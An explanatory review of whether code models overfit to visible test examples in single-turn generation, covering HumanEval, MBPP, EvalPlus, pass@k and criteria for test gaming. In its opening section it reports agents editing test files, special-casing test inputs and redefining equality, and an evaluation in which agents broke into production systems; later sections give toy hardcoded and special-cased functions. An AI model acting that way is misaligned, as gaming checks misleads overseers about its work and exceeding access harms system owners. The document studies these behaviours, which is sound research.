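# Overfitting to visible examples in single-turn code generation

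## What does a code model see in a single turn, and what would count as gaming a test?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a description of what they should do. In single-turn code generation, the model receives one prompt and writes a complete program in one reply, without using tools, running code or making a second attempt. The prompt contains a specification, which states, usually in ordinary language, what the program should do for every valid input. It often also contains a few visible tests, which are example inputs with the outputs a correct program would return. Researchers then typically run the program on hidden tests, which were not in the prompt, and count the problem as solved if the program passes all of them.

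*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes input-output examples as an under-specification of what a program does. Many different programs can give the same outputs on two or three inputs but different outputs on others. Older research on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, often had only such examples or a set of logical constraints to work from. Language models made a looser kind of request possible, which *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes as a short natural-language description, possibly with two or three examples. The description is meant to settle what the examples leave open, but it does not always do so. Overfitting to visible examples means producing or selecting a program that fits the visible tests but fails on other valid inputs.

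In agentic coding, the model instead works over many steps inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, feedback and further attempts. It can read files, run tests and revise its code, which gives it more ways to pass a test without doing the job. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the specification and examined how agents passed them. Some agents edited the test files despite an instruction not to. Others added code that recognized a particular test input and returned the expected answer, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, sees the same pattern in an incident outside benchmarks. Agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were given tasks that were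 impossible as configured, looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault, and ended up breaking into the production systems of a major AI platform. Knowing whether a simpler form of this behavior came earlier would help locate its cause. If models with no tools and a single reply already gamed the tests they could see, then prompts or training can produce the behavior without an agentic setting. If they did not, then access to test files, feedback and repeated attempts become more likely causes.

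### What the prompt shows and what grades the answer

*SFS* (Light, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a coding task as a prompt *p* and a set of hidden tests *H*, sometimes with a set of visible tests *V*. The solver may check a candidate program against *V* before submitting it, but may not see *H*. A model working in a single turn can only read *V* as text in the prompt. "Visible" can therefore mean that the model reads the examples while it writes, or that a selection program outside the model runs them afterward on samples the model has already written.

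Benchmarks differ in how they divide tests into visible and hidden ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt consists of a header, which gives the function's name and arguments, and a docstring, which describes what the function does. Docstrings generally include examples, though their number and format vary. One problem is to add 1 to every element of a list, and its docstring shows [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. A separate suite of tests is used to grade the answer.

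MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) uses the same tests to prompt the model and to grade its answer. Austin and colleagues had crowdworkers write 974 short problems, each with a description (typically one sentence), a solution and three assert statements. An assert is a line of code that raises an error unless the stated condition holds. The prompt contains the description, an instruction to satisfy the tests, and all three asserts. One problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, and its asserts check that 73 is and that 70 and 23 are not. A program that returned True for 73 and False for everything else would pass all three.

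Three later or larger benchmarks take their problems from programming contests and practice sites. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems and gave the model the raw text of each statement, 293 words on average. According to Chen and colleagues, these statements come with three examples. Li and colleagues built CodeContests and added many tests to the contest site's own hidden ones. They made these by altering existing inputs, running 30 known correct solutions on each new input, and keeping it if all 30 agreed on the output. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, recorded each problem's release date, which lets evaluators limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so for its problems they used GPT-4-Turbo to write programs that generate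 test inputs.

An example in a contest statement can contain a lot of information. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reproduces a problem about "beautiful" numbers, whose digits have a product divisible by their sum. The statement gives the range 10 to 20, the answer 2, and an explanation that the two beautiful numbers are 10 and 20. Silva and Perera also point out that LiveCodeBench supplies such examples twice, in the statement and as public tests that a scaffold can run.

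| Benchmark | What the prompt shows | What grades the answer |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Function header and docstring, usually with examples | Separate suite, 7.7 tests per problem on average |
| MBPP | Short description and three asserts | The same three asserts |
| APPS | Problem statement with examples | Hidden suite, 21.2 tests on average |
| CodeContests | Problem statement with examples, 1.7 on average | Hidden suite, on average 9.4 tests from the contest site and 192.7 generated ones |
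| LiveCodeBench | Problem statement with examples | Hidden suite, about 17 tests on average |

These formats determine whether a model can pass the tests by hardcoding, which means returning stored outputs for the example inputs instead of computing them. A hardcoded program counts as a solution on MBPP, but on the other four benchmarks it will normally fail as soon as a hidden test uses a new input. A pass rate therefore cannot show how often a model hardcodes, because it doesn't separate hardcoded programs from other successes on MBPP or from other failures elsewhere. To find out, someone has to read the programs or run them on extra inputs.

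Jain and colleagues also include a self-repair task, in which the model receives its own failed program with an error message or the failing test, and writes a new version. Because this is a second attempt with feedback, it falls outside single-turn generation even though the model has no tools.

### How pass@k turns samples into a score

The usual score on such benchmarks is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the grading tests. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields different programs on different tries. Chen and colleagues draw n programs per problem, count the number c that pass, and compute:

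pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for one problem and c = 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs, of which C(7, 2) = 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. A more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.30)², gives 0.51. Chen and colleagues, who used 200 samples per problem, show that this formula gives too low a value on average.

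The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval with one sample and 72.3% with 100. The higher score assumes that someone can pick the right program out of the 100, which in effect requires knowing the grading tests. Li and colleagues use a stricter measure for AlphaCode, their contest-programming system. It may submit only ten programs per problem, however many it samples, and it may select them using the examples in the problem statement but not the hidden tests.

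Sampling on this scale is still single-turn generation rather than agentic coding, because the model writes each program in a fresh reply and receives no results from the others. But it adds a selection step, where a wrong program can be chosen because it passes the visible tests. Any overfitting introduced at this step comes from how the programs are selected rather than how they are written.

Researchers still use both the formula and the benchmark. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, score five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with one program per problem. HumanEval+ is the EvalPlus version of HumanEval and has roughly 764 tests per problem. It has so many because pass@k counts any program that passes the tests as correct. A false positive is a wrong program that passes every test in the grading suite. Weak-test inflation is the amount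 by which false positives raise a benchmark score.

### Four wrong programs for one task

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns True if *n* is prime and False otherwise, and shows three cases: 2 gives True, 7 gives True and 8 gives False. The simplest method is trial division, which tries dividing *n* by every smaller number from 2 upward.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, n):
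        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

This program passes all three visible cases, but it also returns True for 1, which is not prime, because the loop has no divisors to try. The method is right but is missing a condition, so this is an ordinary mistake.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 2 or n % 2 == 1
```

The rule "n is 2 or odd" also fits the three cases, but it fails on 9, 15, 21 and infinitely many other numbers. It is a general rule because it computes an answer for every input, though it is not the rule in the specification.

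```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 2 or n == 7
```

This is hardcoding. The program contains the two inputs for which the prompt showed True, and nothing about primes.

For the last program, suppose the visible case for 7 now mistakenly expects False. Zhong and colleagues use this same error to illustrate their benchmark. No correct program can pass this test, but the following program does.

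```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The routine is correct except for its first branch. Adding a branch for a particular test input to otherwise general code is special-casing.

Error counts don't distinguish these kinds of program. On the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the ordinary slip and the special-cased routine are each wrong once, at 1 and 7 respectively. The "odd" rule is wrong 26 times, while the hardcoded program is wrong only 23 times even though it ignores the task altogether.

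Real samples can be harder to classify than invented ones. HumanEval includes a primality problem, and Chen and colleagues print eight of Codex's answers to it. The docstring gives seven examples, one of which shows that 1 should return False. Four of the eight answers use trial division and return True for 1, which contradicts an example in the prompt and is close to the opposite of overfitting. A fifth wrong answer is an empty stub. One of the three answers that passed has a branch that returns False when *n* equals 1. This looks like special-casing for a visible test, but the definition of a prime also requires it. The same program returns True for 0, so on a strict reading of the specification it is a false positive.

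### Four criteria

As the Codex answers suggest, the code alone often does not settle what kind of error it contains. Four criteria bring in the tests and the model as well:

1. Visibility: the tests were visible to the model, or to the software that chose among its samples.
2. Dependence: changing those tests would change the program.
3. Failure: the program fails on other valid inputs, or breaks the specification.
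4. Knowledge: the model had grounds to know this.

Visibility is the easiest criterion to check because it follows from the benchmark's format, and checking it rules out many false positives. If a wrong program passes a hidden test suite that neither the model nor any selection step had access to, the suite was too weak, and there is no reason to assume the program was written to game it.

Finding out whether a program depends on the visible tests takes an experiment, such as replacing the three primality cases with 3 True, 9 False and 11 True and asking again. A model that hardcodes should now accept only 3 and 11. A model that took the "odd" rule from the examples should drop it, because 9 contradicts it. The slip in trial division should remain. Replies vary at random, so the comparison needs many samples under each set of tests. Dependence counts against a program only when the wrong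 part of the program depends on the visible tests, since examples are there for the model to use. If the prompt had shown that 1 gives False, for example, a model might have added the missing condition and been right.

The failure criterion has two halves because a search for failures on other inputs would miss special-casing. The routine with a branch for 7 handles every other input correctly and is wrong only on 7, where it matches the test but violates the specification. Zhong and colleagues use tests that contradict the specification, so any pass is a violation.

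The question of what a model knows goes back to a distinction that Chen and colleagues drew between incompetent and misaligned models. An incompetent model writes bad code because it can't do better. They call a model misaligned if the user would have preferred a different output and the model could both produce that output and tell when users want one or the other. To test Codex, they began the prompt with three solved problems. When the solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code for the next problem than when the solutions were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little.

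That experiment is good evidence that Codex could write better code, since the same model did better after clean examples. It is weaker evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little further training would enable the model to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the model did worse because buggy code was unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to be a large factor because such code is common in the GitHub files Codex trained on. For the primality task, comparable evidence would be that the model writes a correct function when the prompt shows no cases and correctly answers whether 7 is prime.

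### Whether gaming requires knowledge

Visibility, dependence and failure together show that the visible tests led to a wrong program. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to count as gaming. Most of them discuss the question under the term reward hacking, the general name for scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

Gomez uses an "act-based" definition, fixed before the analysis. A run counts as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer, whether from the problem statement, a visible test or some other lookup, or if it modifies the test files. Changing a test file counts even if the submitted solution is correct. This rule is attractive because it requires no theory of what the model understood. The program that accepts only 2 and 7 is a hack under this definition, whatever produced it. The "odd" rule would probably not count, because it computes its answer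 and the language model that judges the code for Gomez has separate labels for heuristics and for errors.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, also classifies behavior by observable evidence, and it lists tampering with tests separately from overfitting to visible ones. The distinction is useful here because a model that writes a single reply cannot edit the test files but can still overfit to the visible tests. In principle, it could also use a few cruder tricks, such as writing a program that, when run, redefines equality or inspects the code that calls it.

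Other definitions refer to purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a language model to judge an agent's edits and instructs it to look for code "whose purpose is to pass the tests" by something other than a correct general implementation. However, the judge sees only one edit at a time, and the instructions name mechanisms, such as branches that detect specific test inputs, any one of which is sufficient. In practice the judge infers purpose from the edit itself, so this definition is closer to Gomez's than its wording suggests. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, separates motive from outcome more thoroughly. Its taxonomy distinguishes reward hacking from failures of capability, and it treats some actions as signs of intent even when they achieve nothing, for instance because the testing software overwrites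 the file that the agent changed.

Whether the definition requires knowledge matters most for weak models. Suppose a model from 2021 could not write a primality test and fell back on accepting 2 and 7. Gomez's definition would call this hacking, while that of Chen and colleagues would call it incompetence. One argument for leaving knowledge out is that it is hard to establish, and Chen and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far such a model can be described as having intent. But without that requirement, "gaming" covers any bad use of examples and no longer singles out what makes the agents' behavior worrying, which is that they pass tests in a way they had reason to think the user would reject.

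It seems best to keep both descriptions and give them different names. A program that meets the criteria of visibility, dependence and failure is a weak analogue of test gaming. Test gaming proper means passing tests by a route that the model has grounds to know is not what the user asked for, so showing it also requires evidence of those grounds. Having grounds to know is a lower standard than intent because it depends on what the prompt said and what the model can demonstrably do, not on what, if anything, the model was trying to achieve.

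Even this lower bar depends on how the prompt presents the tests. An MBPP prompt includes an instruction to satisfy the three asserts, so a model that fits them is doing part of what the user asked. The prompt has no instruction about which to follow if the description and an assert disagree. Zhong and colleagues told their agents to put the specification first, so the same branch for 7 is much stronger evidence of gaming in their setting than in an MBPP answer. A single reply also provides less to examine than an agent's run, because it has no sequence of edits, no failed attempt before the suspicious one and often no explanation. Evidence about what a single-turn model had reason to know has to come mostly from the wording of the prompt and the same model's answers to other prompts.

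## Do weak hidden tests reveal gaming, or mistakes that went uncaught?

HumanEval was one of the most widely used benchmarks for code models by 2023, but many of the programs that passed it were wrong. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote far more tests for the same 164 problems, and almost all of the 26 models they tested scored lower. Most of the evidence suggests that the models made mistakes that the original tests were too few and too simple to catch, rather than showing an early form of the gaming seen in some coding agents, which also pass tests without doing the task.

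### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues called their method EvalPlus and the extended benchmark HumanEval+. By their count, the original suite has 9.6 tests per problem on average. Four problems that compare answers on more than 100 random inputs pull this figure up, and without them it is 7.3. HumanEval+ has 764.1. The method has four steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** ChatGPT receives the reference solution (the benchmark's own answer to the problem), a few existing test inputs and an instruction to produce interesting new ones. Three such prompts yield about 30 inputs per problem. A language model is useful here because it can respect conditions that a random generator would break, such as a requirement that a string be a palindrome.
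2. **Type-aware mutation.** A program picks an input at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type. It raises or lowers a whole number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or repeats part of a string. Each valid result joins the pool and can change again. Within an hour per problem, this produces about 1,000 more inputs.
3. **Input contracts.** Liu and colleagues wrote conditions for 83 of the problems, such as "n must be greater than 0", and discarded any input that broke them. A function should not fail a test for mishandling an input it was never meant to receive.
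4. **Comparison.** The candidate program and the reference solution both run on every input, and their outputs must match. The candidate must also finish each test within 200 milliseconds or four times the reference's running time, whichever is longer.

The reference solutions generate the expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out by hand, but any error in a solution becomes an error in the tests. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote and tested all 164 reference solutions before using them.

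### What share of the passing programs was wrong?

The scores below come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word and so writes one fixed program per problem. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Original tests | HumanEval+ | Drop in percentage points | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that had passed |
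|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 6.1 | 19% | 8% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% | 4% |

GPT-4 passed the original tests on 145 of 164 problems and the extended tests on 125, so its score fell by 12.2 percentage points. About 14% of the programs that had passed the original tests (20 of 145) failed the extended ones. These two measures can rank models differently. InCoder's score fell by only 3.7 points, but so few of its programs had passed the original tests that this drop amounted to nearly a quarter of them.

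The inflation was uneven enough to change rankings. Neither of the two CodeLlama models in the table scored higher than ChatGPT on the original tests, but both did on HumanEval+.

The last column shows how many of the programs that HumanEval+ rejects had passed the original tests. For InCoder it was 6 out of 144, and for GPT-4 it was 20 out of 39. The most capable model's wrong programs were the most likely to pass. A simpler explanation than gaming is that a capable model gets the main part of a problem right, so its remaining errors affect only unusual inputs, which a small test suite rarely includes.

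One of ChatGPT's programs shows what such an error looks like. The task is to return the distinct elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. In outline, the program was:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first two lines of the body find the common elements and sort them, but the last line converts the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets do not keep their elements in order. The original tests did not reveal this. In one, the lists are [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and the program correctly returns [2, 3, 4] because Python happens to return very small whole numbers from a set in ascending order. HumanEval+ adds a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1] and the answer should be [1, 6, 8], but the program puts 8 first. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and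 places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8, so 8 goes into the first slot.

This program does not refer to any test value. It performs the sort the specification requires and then undoes it with a redundant conversion, which would be an odd way to target the tests.

### Why a false positive is weak evidence of gaming

The added tests did not exist when these models wrote their programs, so no model could have fitted a program to them. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 2.7 docstring examples per HumanEval prompt and 7.7 grading tests per problem. Even if every example were also a grading test, a typical false positive would have passed about five tests that the prompt did not show. A program that only stored the example outputs would normally fail those five. The original suite,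 though weak, was therefore strong enough to remove most hardcoded programs before EvalPlus tested the rest. Hardcoded programs could still have passed on problems with very few tests, and at least one problem has only one.

Human programmers made the same kind of error. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions, they found defects in 18 of the 164 originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One defective solution was meant to check whether a date is valid. It has separate conditions for months with 31 days and months with 30 days. Each should hold only if the month matches and the day is out of range, but the programmer left out the brackets around the two checks on the day.

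Python evaluates `and` before `or`. The second condition is therefore true for any month when the day is above 30, and the function rejects December 31. No test in the original suite used such a date.

These 18 solutions are 11% of the human-written ones, close to the 14% of GPT-4's passing programs that were wrong. The comparison is loose because the programmers worked under different conditions from a model answering a prompt, but it shows that competent programmers with no reason to game a test produced false positives at a similar rate. The count depends on how one treats unclear specifications. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) reports that 21 of the original solutions fail HumanEval+, but sets five aside because the task description is too ambiguous to tell whether the code is wrong.

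Models also make these errors when there are no visible tests to fit. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave models short requests in ordinary language, such as "parse a compact integer range", and graded the results on a hidden suite. Claude Opus 4.8's function rejected reversed ranges with a clear message but crashed with an obscure error on malformed text such as "1-2-3". On eight such tasks, only 54% of its programs were fully correct.

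The same experiment supports the simpler explanation of GPT-4's high figure in the table. Haeri and Ghelichi had a second model write tests from the request alone and told it to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Those tests caught 11 of 15 faulty programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 15 by the larger Sonnet 4.6 and 2 of 11 by Opus 4.8, the largest of the three. The tests missed a larger share of the stronger models' faulty programs, even though none of the models had seen a test.

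### Two ways the benchmark could still have helped

The case for gaming has some support, because docstring examples and grading tests overlap. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found a usable example in 157 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They removed the example inputs from the tests behind their main score so that a model would not get credit for inputs it had already seen. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) uses docstring examples as public checks and EvalPlus tests for final grading, and does not claim that the two sets are independent. Where most of a problem's original tests repeat its examples, a program that fits only the examples could pass those tests. HumanEval+ would then expose real overfitting, but its score would not distinguish that program from one with an ordinary bug.

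MBPP prompts show all three tests used for grading. MBPP+, the EvalPlus version, has 378 problems and many more tests. A program that passes MBPP but fails MBPP+ passes every visible test but fails on other valid inputs, so it meets two of the four criteria for a weak analogue of test gaming, visibility and failure. It is still unclear whether the error depends on the visible tests, because the model might have made the same mistake if the prompt had contained only the description.

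Wang and colleagues describe a program that looks like overfitting. The task is to decide whether a number is the product of three primes, but InCoder-1.3B's program only checks whether the number is below 100 and divisible by 3. This check gives the right answer for 5, 10 and 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples in the prompt may have led the model to a superficial pattern, though they did not test this by changing the examples. The program failed some of the original tests, so it did not contribute to the score inflation caused by weak tests.

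A second possibility is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems or solutions were in the model's training data. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder set of Python problems, lists contamination among the weaknesses of both HumanEval and MBPP. It could produce false positives, because a model that had memorized the original date checker would leave out the same brackets, pass the original suite and fail HumanEval+.

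Defects shared with the reference solutions can explain only part of the gap. There were 18 defective reference solutions, while GPT-4 alone had 20 false positives, so at least two of its errors must have come from somewhere else. The number is probably larger, since it would be two only if GPT-4 had reproduced all 18 defects. A model might also have memorized faulty solutions posted by others. Comparing each false positive with the original reference would show whether they fail on the same inputs for the same reason.

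Memorization would also be a different problem from overfitting to visible examples, because a model that recalls a stored solution would write the same program if the docstring examples changed. Contamination does not always widen the gap between the two scores, since a model that has memorized a correct solution passes both suites, which raises both scores.

### What kinds of mistake were they?

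The most direct evidence would be a list of the programs that fail only the added tests, sorted by cause. No study considered here provides one for the EvalPlus results, but several come close.

Wang and colleagues examined 557 wrong programs that six models had written for HumanEval. They checked programs by hand as well as running the tests, and found 19 that passed every test but were still wrong. They print one of these, by GPT-3.5, which converts a number to another base by repeated division. It stops when the number reaches 0, so for an input of 0 it returns an empty string instead of "0". They classify this as an incorrect condition, which is one of the two most common causes across all 557 programs, along with taking a wrong approach to the task altogether. They do not break down the causes separately for the 19. These 19 are probably only a fraction of the total, since automated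 testing rejected 20 programs from GPT-4 and 16 from ChatGPT that had passed.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorts buggy programs from three early models, Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, into categories. One category, "prompt-biased code", covers programs that rely too heavily on the examples or on particular words in the prompt. This is close to overfitting to visible examples. It was one of the less common patterns, and it occurred more often with Codex and CodeGen than with PanGu-Coder. Missing a corner case was the second most common pattern, at 15.27% of the buggy programs. These figures cover buggy programs in general, so they do not show how many of the prompt-biased ones would have passed a weak test suite.

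To make HumanEval+ faster to run, Liu and colleagues built smaller test suites. For one of them, they chose only tests that had exposed wrong programs by other models, without using any of GPT-4's programs. About 14 of these tests per problem were enough to lower GPT-4's score to 78.7%, catching 16 of its 20 false positives. Models from different developers evidently tended to fail on the same inputs. Commonly overlooked edge cases would explain this well, but a shared tendency to overfit would produce a similar pattern, because every model's prompt contained the same docstring examples.

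Studies of larger programs also find weak tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix real issues in open-source projects, and *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes fixes that passed the benchmark's tests even though they were incomplete or changed the wrong files. One left out the error handling that the human fix included. The same study found that some issue descriptions and comments contained the solution, so a model could also pass by copying it. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), reviewers compared 212 commits written by models with the human versions. The errors they found included partial fixes, wrong solutions and patches that changed nothing. A model can make any of these errors by doing too little or misunderstanding the problem, without knowing anything about the tests.

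### Stronger tests for contest problems

Contest problems need a different kind of test, because a program can fail by being too slow as well as by giving a wrong answer. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A simple program that follows each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which tend to be shallow. It is much too slow when the tree is one long chain, so a test must include such a chain to reject it.

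HardTests, built by He and colleagues, contains tests for 26,600 problems. A language model writes some small inputs directly, then writes programs that generate larger ones. Some of these programs draw random values from the allowed range, and others produce inputs that lead to each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no". For hard cases, the model first describes plausible but flawed solutions, then writes programs to generate inputs that would make them fail. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions, which are checked for agreement with one another.

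They measured the quality of each test suite by comparing its verdicts with those of the original contest sites. The table shows their results for HardTests, CodeContests and TACO, an earlier collection of contest problems. The first figure in each cell is the share of passing programs that were wrong, and the second is the share of correct programs that the tests rejected. Both are averages over four difficulty levels.

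| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% / 21% | 48% / 14% | 21% / 8% |
| GPT-4o | 12% / 25% | 15% / 11% | 7% / 4% |
| Human contestants | 19% / 19% | 22% / 14% | 21% / 7% |

Nearly half of the small Qwen model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. On the hardest problems the figure was 89%, and it was still 44% with HardTests. These rates are high partly because the model was rarely right. When a model solves very few problems, most of the programs that pass can be wrong even if the tests reject most wrong programs.

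Of the human submissions that passed the CodeContests tests, 22% were wrong, a higher share than for GPT-4o. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the human programs came from a different set of problems. But gaming cannot account for the human false positives, because the contestants wrote their programs for the contest site and not for these tests. Speed explains some of the difference between humans and models. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those by the three models in the study failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of those by humans, and a program that is slow but otherwise correct has not overfitted.

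Weak tests matter more when developers use them for training, because each false positive then rewards a wrong program. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. The reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They evaluated both models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
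| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The gain is substantial at pass@10 but only about one problem at pass@1. Better tests made the training more useful, but the comparison doesn't show what the model learned from the weaker ones. TACO's tests also rejected many correct programs, so the model may have learned less because its rewards were noisy, without learning to exploit the tests.

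He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own answers, using either answers that passed their tests, answers that failed them, or a random mixture. All three versions scored lower at pass@1 than the original model, and the random mixture did worst, at 32.8%, though the version trained on passing answers reached 60.0% at pass@10. This experiment varied the correctness of the training answers but not the tests, so it provides less evidence about the effect of weak tests than the reinforcement learning comparison does.

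Automatically generated suites still have gaps. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) showed models a faulty program and asked for a single input that would make it fail. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time, while two expert human programmers succeeded 93.3% of the time on a sample of 20 problems. When the model could write 20 tests per problem without aiming at a particular program, those tests together caught 95.7% of the faulty submissions, so writing many tests makes up for much of the difficulty of writing precise ones. Excessive running time was among the hardest faults for the model to expose, with a success rate of 21.2%.

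### How large is the gap for recent models?

For the strongest recent models, the original HumanEval tests can inflate scores only slightly. Haeri and Ghelichi ran five models on 24 HumanEval problems, three times each, and graded the programs with the EvalPlus tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got 3% wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, GPT-5.3-codex 8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 12%. The exact gap between original and EvalPlus scores can't be calculated without the models' scores on the original tests alone, but it can't exceed the share of programs that EvalPlus rejects, because the EvalPlus tests include the original ones. On this small sample, the gap is therefore at most about 3 percentage points for the two best models and about 12 for Haiku 4.5, compared with 12.2 for GPT-4 in 2023.

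Of the 360 programs, 22 were wrong, and Haeri and Ghelichi describe the errors as ordinary logic mistakes, such as a loop that stops one number too early. On their own tasks, where the request didn't state the edge cases, GPT-5.3-codex got 50% wrong and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 67% wrong. A clear specification with worked examples evidently prevents many of the errors that a vague request allows.

The small gap does not prove that current models are free of the problem. HumanEval+ has been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on its tests or corrected solutions. One can be confident that the added tests were new to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but this would need checking for a model released in 2026. A benchmark of recent problems with strong hidden tests would give better evidence.

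### Tests that reject correct programs

Test suites can also make scores too low. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass@128 of only 12.45% on a set of MBPP prompts that didn't give the function name the tests expected. When the prompts included the name, pass@128 rose to 79.38%. Most of the apparent failures therefore came from the missing name and had little to do with whether the model could solve the problem.

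Other cases involve disagreement about what the program should do. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines tasks that several models consistently failed. In the hard portion of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, it finds many prompts that leave details open while the tests accept only one choice, so a model can make a reasonable assumption and still fail. Tests written by language models are prone to the same fault. In experiments by Haeri and Ghelichi, tests written without a detailed specification rejected 33% of correct programs. For one task, the correct output was "1h", but the tests required "1h 0m 0s". EvalPlus reduces this risk by taking expected outputs from a reference solution, although that solution could also misinterpret the task.

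OpenAI reported a similar problem in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. Many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. Together, these faults make a high score harder to interpret. If a test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions and the prompt does not specify which, a model that passes may have guessed correctly or reproduced a solution from its training data.

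## How often did models write the example outputs straight into their code?

The clearest early evidence comes from MBPP, whose prompts show the same three asserts used to grade the answer. Austin and colleagues found that their largest model hardcoded the expected outputs only "very occasionally". Later studies have found more cases of code tied to the prompt's examples, but none gives a reliable rate of hardcoding for ordinary prompts.

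### MBPP, where hardcoding would have earned full marks

Austin and colleagues tested models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The models had learned from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and had seen code mainly on web pages such as those on question-and-answer sites. Each model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 problems, and a problem counted as solved if at least one program passed all three asserts.

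To see how much the asserts mattered, they gave the 137-billion-parameter model prompts containing between zero and three of them.

| Asserts in the prompt | Problems solved | Share of all programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

A program that stored only the outputs shown in the prompt would usually fail when the prompt showed one assert, because the other two worked as hidden tests, but it would pass when the prompt showed all three. If models had hardcoded outputs often, the share of passing programs should have risen sharply between one assert and three, but it rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Adding the first assert raised the share more, probably because it showed what kind of arguments the function would receive and what it should return.

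The low pass rate is evidence against frequent hardcoding. A lookup for three inputs is a very simple program, yet 83% of the model's programs failed tests whose answers were in the prompt. At most 16.8% of the programs, those that passed, could have been successfully hardcoded. The true share is probably far lower, since nearly as many passed when the prompt showed only one assert.

Austin and colleagues do not break down hardcoding by model size, so their results cannot show whether larger models did it more or less often. The number of problems solved rose steadily and substantially with size. Even the smallest models wrote valid Python about 80% of the time, so they could probably have hardcoded the examples with a few if-statements.

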